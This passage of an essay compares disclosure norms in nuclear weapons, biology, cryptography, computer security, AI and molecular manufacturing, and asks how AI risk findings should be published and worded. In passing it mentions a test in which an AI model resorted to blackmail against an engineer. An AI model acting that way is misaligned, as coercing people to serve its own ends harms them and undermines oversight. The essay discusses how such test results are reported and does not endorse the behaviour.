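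The policy restricts experiments more than publication. It lets journals decide whether to give sensitive manuscripts extra review, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary, states that the policy is not meant to impede publication. Research done purely on computers is generally exempt, even if it designs new biological agents. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy sets up a group to monitor AI in biology but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. The exemption helps studies like Wittmann's, but a dangerous design on a computer is information that can leak.

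Privately funded laboratories that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the same rules. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and an earlier suspension of this research stays in force until they do. Infectious-disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

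### Cryptographers and the NSA

The American dispute over cryptography began in the 1970s, when university researchers started publishing on a subject that had largely been confined to the National Security Agency. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that presenting such work abroad might violate arms export law. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication, while remaining free to refuse any changes it requested.

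This rule was mild, with no penalty for ignoring it, and it mattered less as research spread to companies and other countries. But it let the agency explain a concern privately and left the final decision with the author. The consultation before the encryption announcements of December 2026 was similar, except that it involved two companies instead of a whole research community.

Secrecy can damage public trust, as it did with the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM designed in the 1970s and the US government adopted. The designers had discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and had strengthened the standard against it, but they kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders knew the NSA had been involved in unexplained design choices, and many suspected a hidden weakness.

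Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack, published it around 1990, and showed that the standard resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the story in 1994. The secret had lasted about 16 years, long enough to be useful. Throughout that time, people drew a false conclusion about those design choices from the accurate report that the NSA had influenced them. Their suspicion had some basis, because the agency had also pressed for a shorter key, which did weaken the standard.

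### Deadlines in computer security

Computer security researchers normally practise coordinated disclosure: they first tell the people who can fix a weakness, then tell the public after an agreed time. Google's Project Zero usually gives a software maker 90 days. If the fix is ready by then, Project Zero allows up to 30 more days for users to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long used 45 days as its default.

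The deadline protects the public from the software maker as well as from attackers. A company that could delay publication indefinitely would have little reason to spend money on a repair, and its customers would never learn that they were at risk. With a deadline, the researcher does not have to prove bad faith by the company. AI developers withheld GPT-2, Mythos Preview and the encryption weaknesses without a deadline that someone else could enforce.

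Agreements of this kind can break down early. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Several large companies secretly prepared repairs and released them together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details for a month. One of them guessed correctly in public, and on 21 July a security company that already knew the details confirmed the guess by mistake. The details had stayed secret for only 13 days after the release, but many organisations had installed the repairs by then.

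### Why publication may help defenders less in AI

AI researchers took much of their language about publication from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as "responsible disclosure", a security term, and its critics also drew on security practice. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped release a copy of the model, argued that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that both sides borrowed too freely from computer security.

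One way to judge whether to publish dual-use research is to compare how much it would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have made the discovery anyway, or if they lack the skill and money to use it. Those who gain most can apply the result but couldn't have found it themselves. Defenders gain only if they didn't already know about the problem, a solution exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

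Software does well on these tests because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Some viruses have no vaccine. Nuclear bombs do worst, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better shelter.

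Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is relatively hard to defend against, because it often exploits social habits instead of faulty code. In one of their examples, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognising people by voice is a useful habit, and no software update can fix the weakness it creates. Automatic detectors offer limited help, because attackers can train AI systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

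Their argument is convincing for impersonation and fake text, but AI now produces several other kinds of findings. A bug that a model discovers in a web browser is an ordinary software flaw, so the ordinary rules fit, although the slow repairs after Mythos Preview suggest that many projects need more than 90 days. The encryption weaknesses are an intermediate case because a defence exists, but moving the whole internet to it takes years.

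When a test shows a model resorting to blackmail, the fault is in the model, and its developer can retrain it centrally, much as a website's owner can change its code. Shevlane and Dafoe note in an appendix that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology itself, fixing the technology becomes the main remedy. Publishing such a test helps criminals very little and gives other developers something to check for. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, results about how AI systems misbehave are among the safest to publish, at least with respect to misuse.

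Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, the information is certain to come out. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is close to the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues proposed for the unilateralist's curse.

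### The fields side by side

The table describes normal practice, mainly in the United States. Every field has exceptions.

| Field | What the norm protects | Who decides | What enforces it | How long it lasts | Is there a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Weapon designs and ways of making bomb material | The government | Criminal law | Until the government declassifies it | No adequate one |
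| Biology | Methods and sequences that make an agent more dangerous | Funders, institutions and journals | Loss of funding, or a journal's refusal | No fixed limit | Sometimes, but vaccines and drugs are slow |
| Cryptography | Practical attacks on systems in use | Researchers, sometimes after consulting a government | Mostly professional custom | Usually until users can switch | Yes, but switching takes years |
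| Computer security | Details of flaws nobody has repaired | The finder and the software maker | Custom, and the threat of publication | Often 45 to 90 days | Usually a repair, if users install it |
| Advanced AI | Models, training methods and some test results | Mostly the developer | Company policy, with occasional government orders | Until the developer changes its mind | Varies from retraining a model to almost nothing |
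| Molecular manufacturing | Future designs for molecular machines | Developers | Nothing beyond voluntary guidelines | Not stated | Unknown |

AI developers decide more on their own than researchers in other dual-use fields do. A biologist who wants to withhold a genetic sequence has to persuade a journal, and a security researcher who wants to wait a year before disclosing a vulnerability has to explain why to colleagues who expect 90 days. An AI company can keep a result secret indefinitely without telling anyone it exists, or publish an alarming one without outside review.

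If molecular manufacturing worked as Drexler described, it would probably belong in the same category as nuclear weapons, since a blueprint for a weapons factory would help an attacker more than a defender. For now, its norms resemble those of ordinary chemistry. Physicists in early 1939 were in a similar position but had very little time to prepare. Within about two months of the discovery of fission, Szilard was asking colleagues to withhold their results. The mirror life group tried to avoid that rush by starting at least ten years early.

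### Rules about misuse, and the few about misreading

Almost all of these norms guard against misuse of information by a capable and hostile person. They barely address the wrong conclusions a well-meaning person might draw from it. Shevlane and Dafoe explicitly limit their main analysis to deliberate harm. The American policy of 2026 comes slightly closer to addressing such mistakes, because it requires researchers to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks and counts an information hazard among the possible harms. But it defines none of these terms, and the safeguards it lists, such as better cybersecurity and restricted access to laboratories, would do nothing to prevent misunderstanding.

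One practical reason is that an official can identify a dangerous genetic sequence, order its removal and punish anyone who publishes it anyway, but nobody can list every ambiguity that should be forbidden. A law against misleading but accurate sentences would also give the government broad power over what people write.

Protection against misuse can cause misreading, as it did with the Data Encryption Standard. It also made the confusion over Fouchier's ferret experiments harder to clear up. A subtler example is the Smyth Report, which the US government published in August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, partly so that citizens could judge nuclear policy for themselves. The censors allowed much of the physics, which was already widely known, but withheld most of the chemistry and engineering. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz has argued that this helped create the popular belief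 that the bomb was chiefly an achievement of physicists, when most of the work had been industrial.

The mirror life warning is the best exception among the dual-use fields. Adamala and colleagues gave a timescale, called their analysis uncertain and invited evidence against it. They also distinguished mirror bacteria from mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make useful drugs, and recommended no new restrictions on most research into such molecules. The danger they described closely resembles grey goo. Drexler did not clearly distinguish useful factories from dangerous replicators until 2004, whereas Adamala and colleagues made the equivalent distinction in their first warning.

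Their care did not prevent every distortion. In September 2025 *The Scientist* ran a headline saying that mirror microbes "could end all life on Earth", a much stronger claim than that they threaten a substantial fraction of species. The argument also spread from organisms to molecules. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) asked whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop, and pointed out that dozens of groups had studied such molecules for three decades. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post from the same week, describes a wider debate about where to draw the line.

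Not all of that debate comes from misreading. The original article recommended preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and experts disagree about the steps leading up to these. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, now gives advice on wording specific to the subject. Its opening sentences call mirror life "hypothetical" and attribute the warning to "some scientists", so a reader who stops there still knows that nobody has made it and that the danger is a matter of judgement.

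Engineers have built a few tools for the same purpose. Since 1990 the nuclear industry has used an international scale from 0 to 7 to tell the public how serious an accident is. Security researchers score software flaws from 0 to 10. When an editor shortens a report, a number is more likely to be kept than a caveat because it fits in a headline. But people misread numbers too. Many organisations treat the security score, which measures how bad a flaw could be, as the chance that someone will attack them. An AI company that published a severity score beside a figure like "84%" would have to make sure journalists didn't confuse the two.

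The most developed rules about wording come from outside dual-use science, in guidelines on reporting suicide. The World Health Organization and many national bodies ask journalists to avoid sensational headlines, detailed descriptions of the method and explanations that blame a single cause, and to tell readers where to find help. The guidelines allow coverage because suicide is a legitimate subject and some coverage does good. Studies have linked stories about people who got through a crisis to fewer deaths.

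There is reasonable evidence that this works. After Austrian experts persuaded newspapers to change their coverage in 1987, suicides and attempts on the Vienna underground fell by more than 80% within about six months and stayed low for years. This was not a controlled experiment, and other things may have changed in the city, but the size and timing of the fall are hard to explain if the coverage made no difference.

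The guidelines address a problem much like the one AI warnings raise, in which millions of people see a story and a very small number of vulnerable readers may act on it. They change how journalists tell the story, but the public still learns what happened. Under similar rules for AI, reporters might put "in a test" in the headline, avoid presenting a few named executives as the only obstacle to survival, and mention peaceful ways to respond.

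Such rules would rest on much weaker evidence than those for reporting suicide. Researchers studied suicide reporting for decades and could count deaths before and after it changed, but attacks inspired by fear of AI are too rare for this. The false beliefs are common enough to measure, so a newspaper could at least test whether rewording a headline leaves fewer readers thinking that the blackmailed engineer was real.
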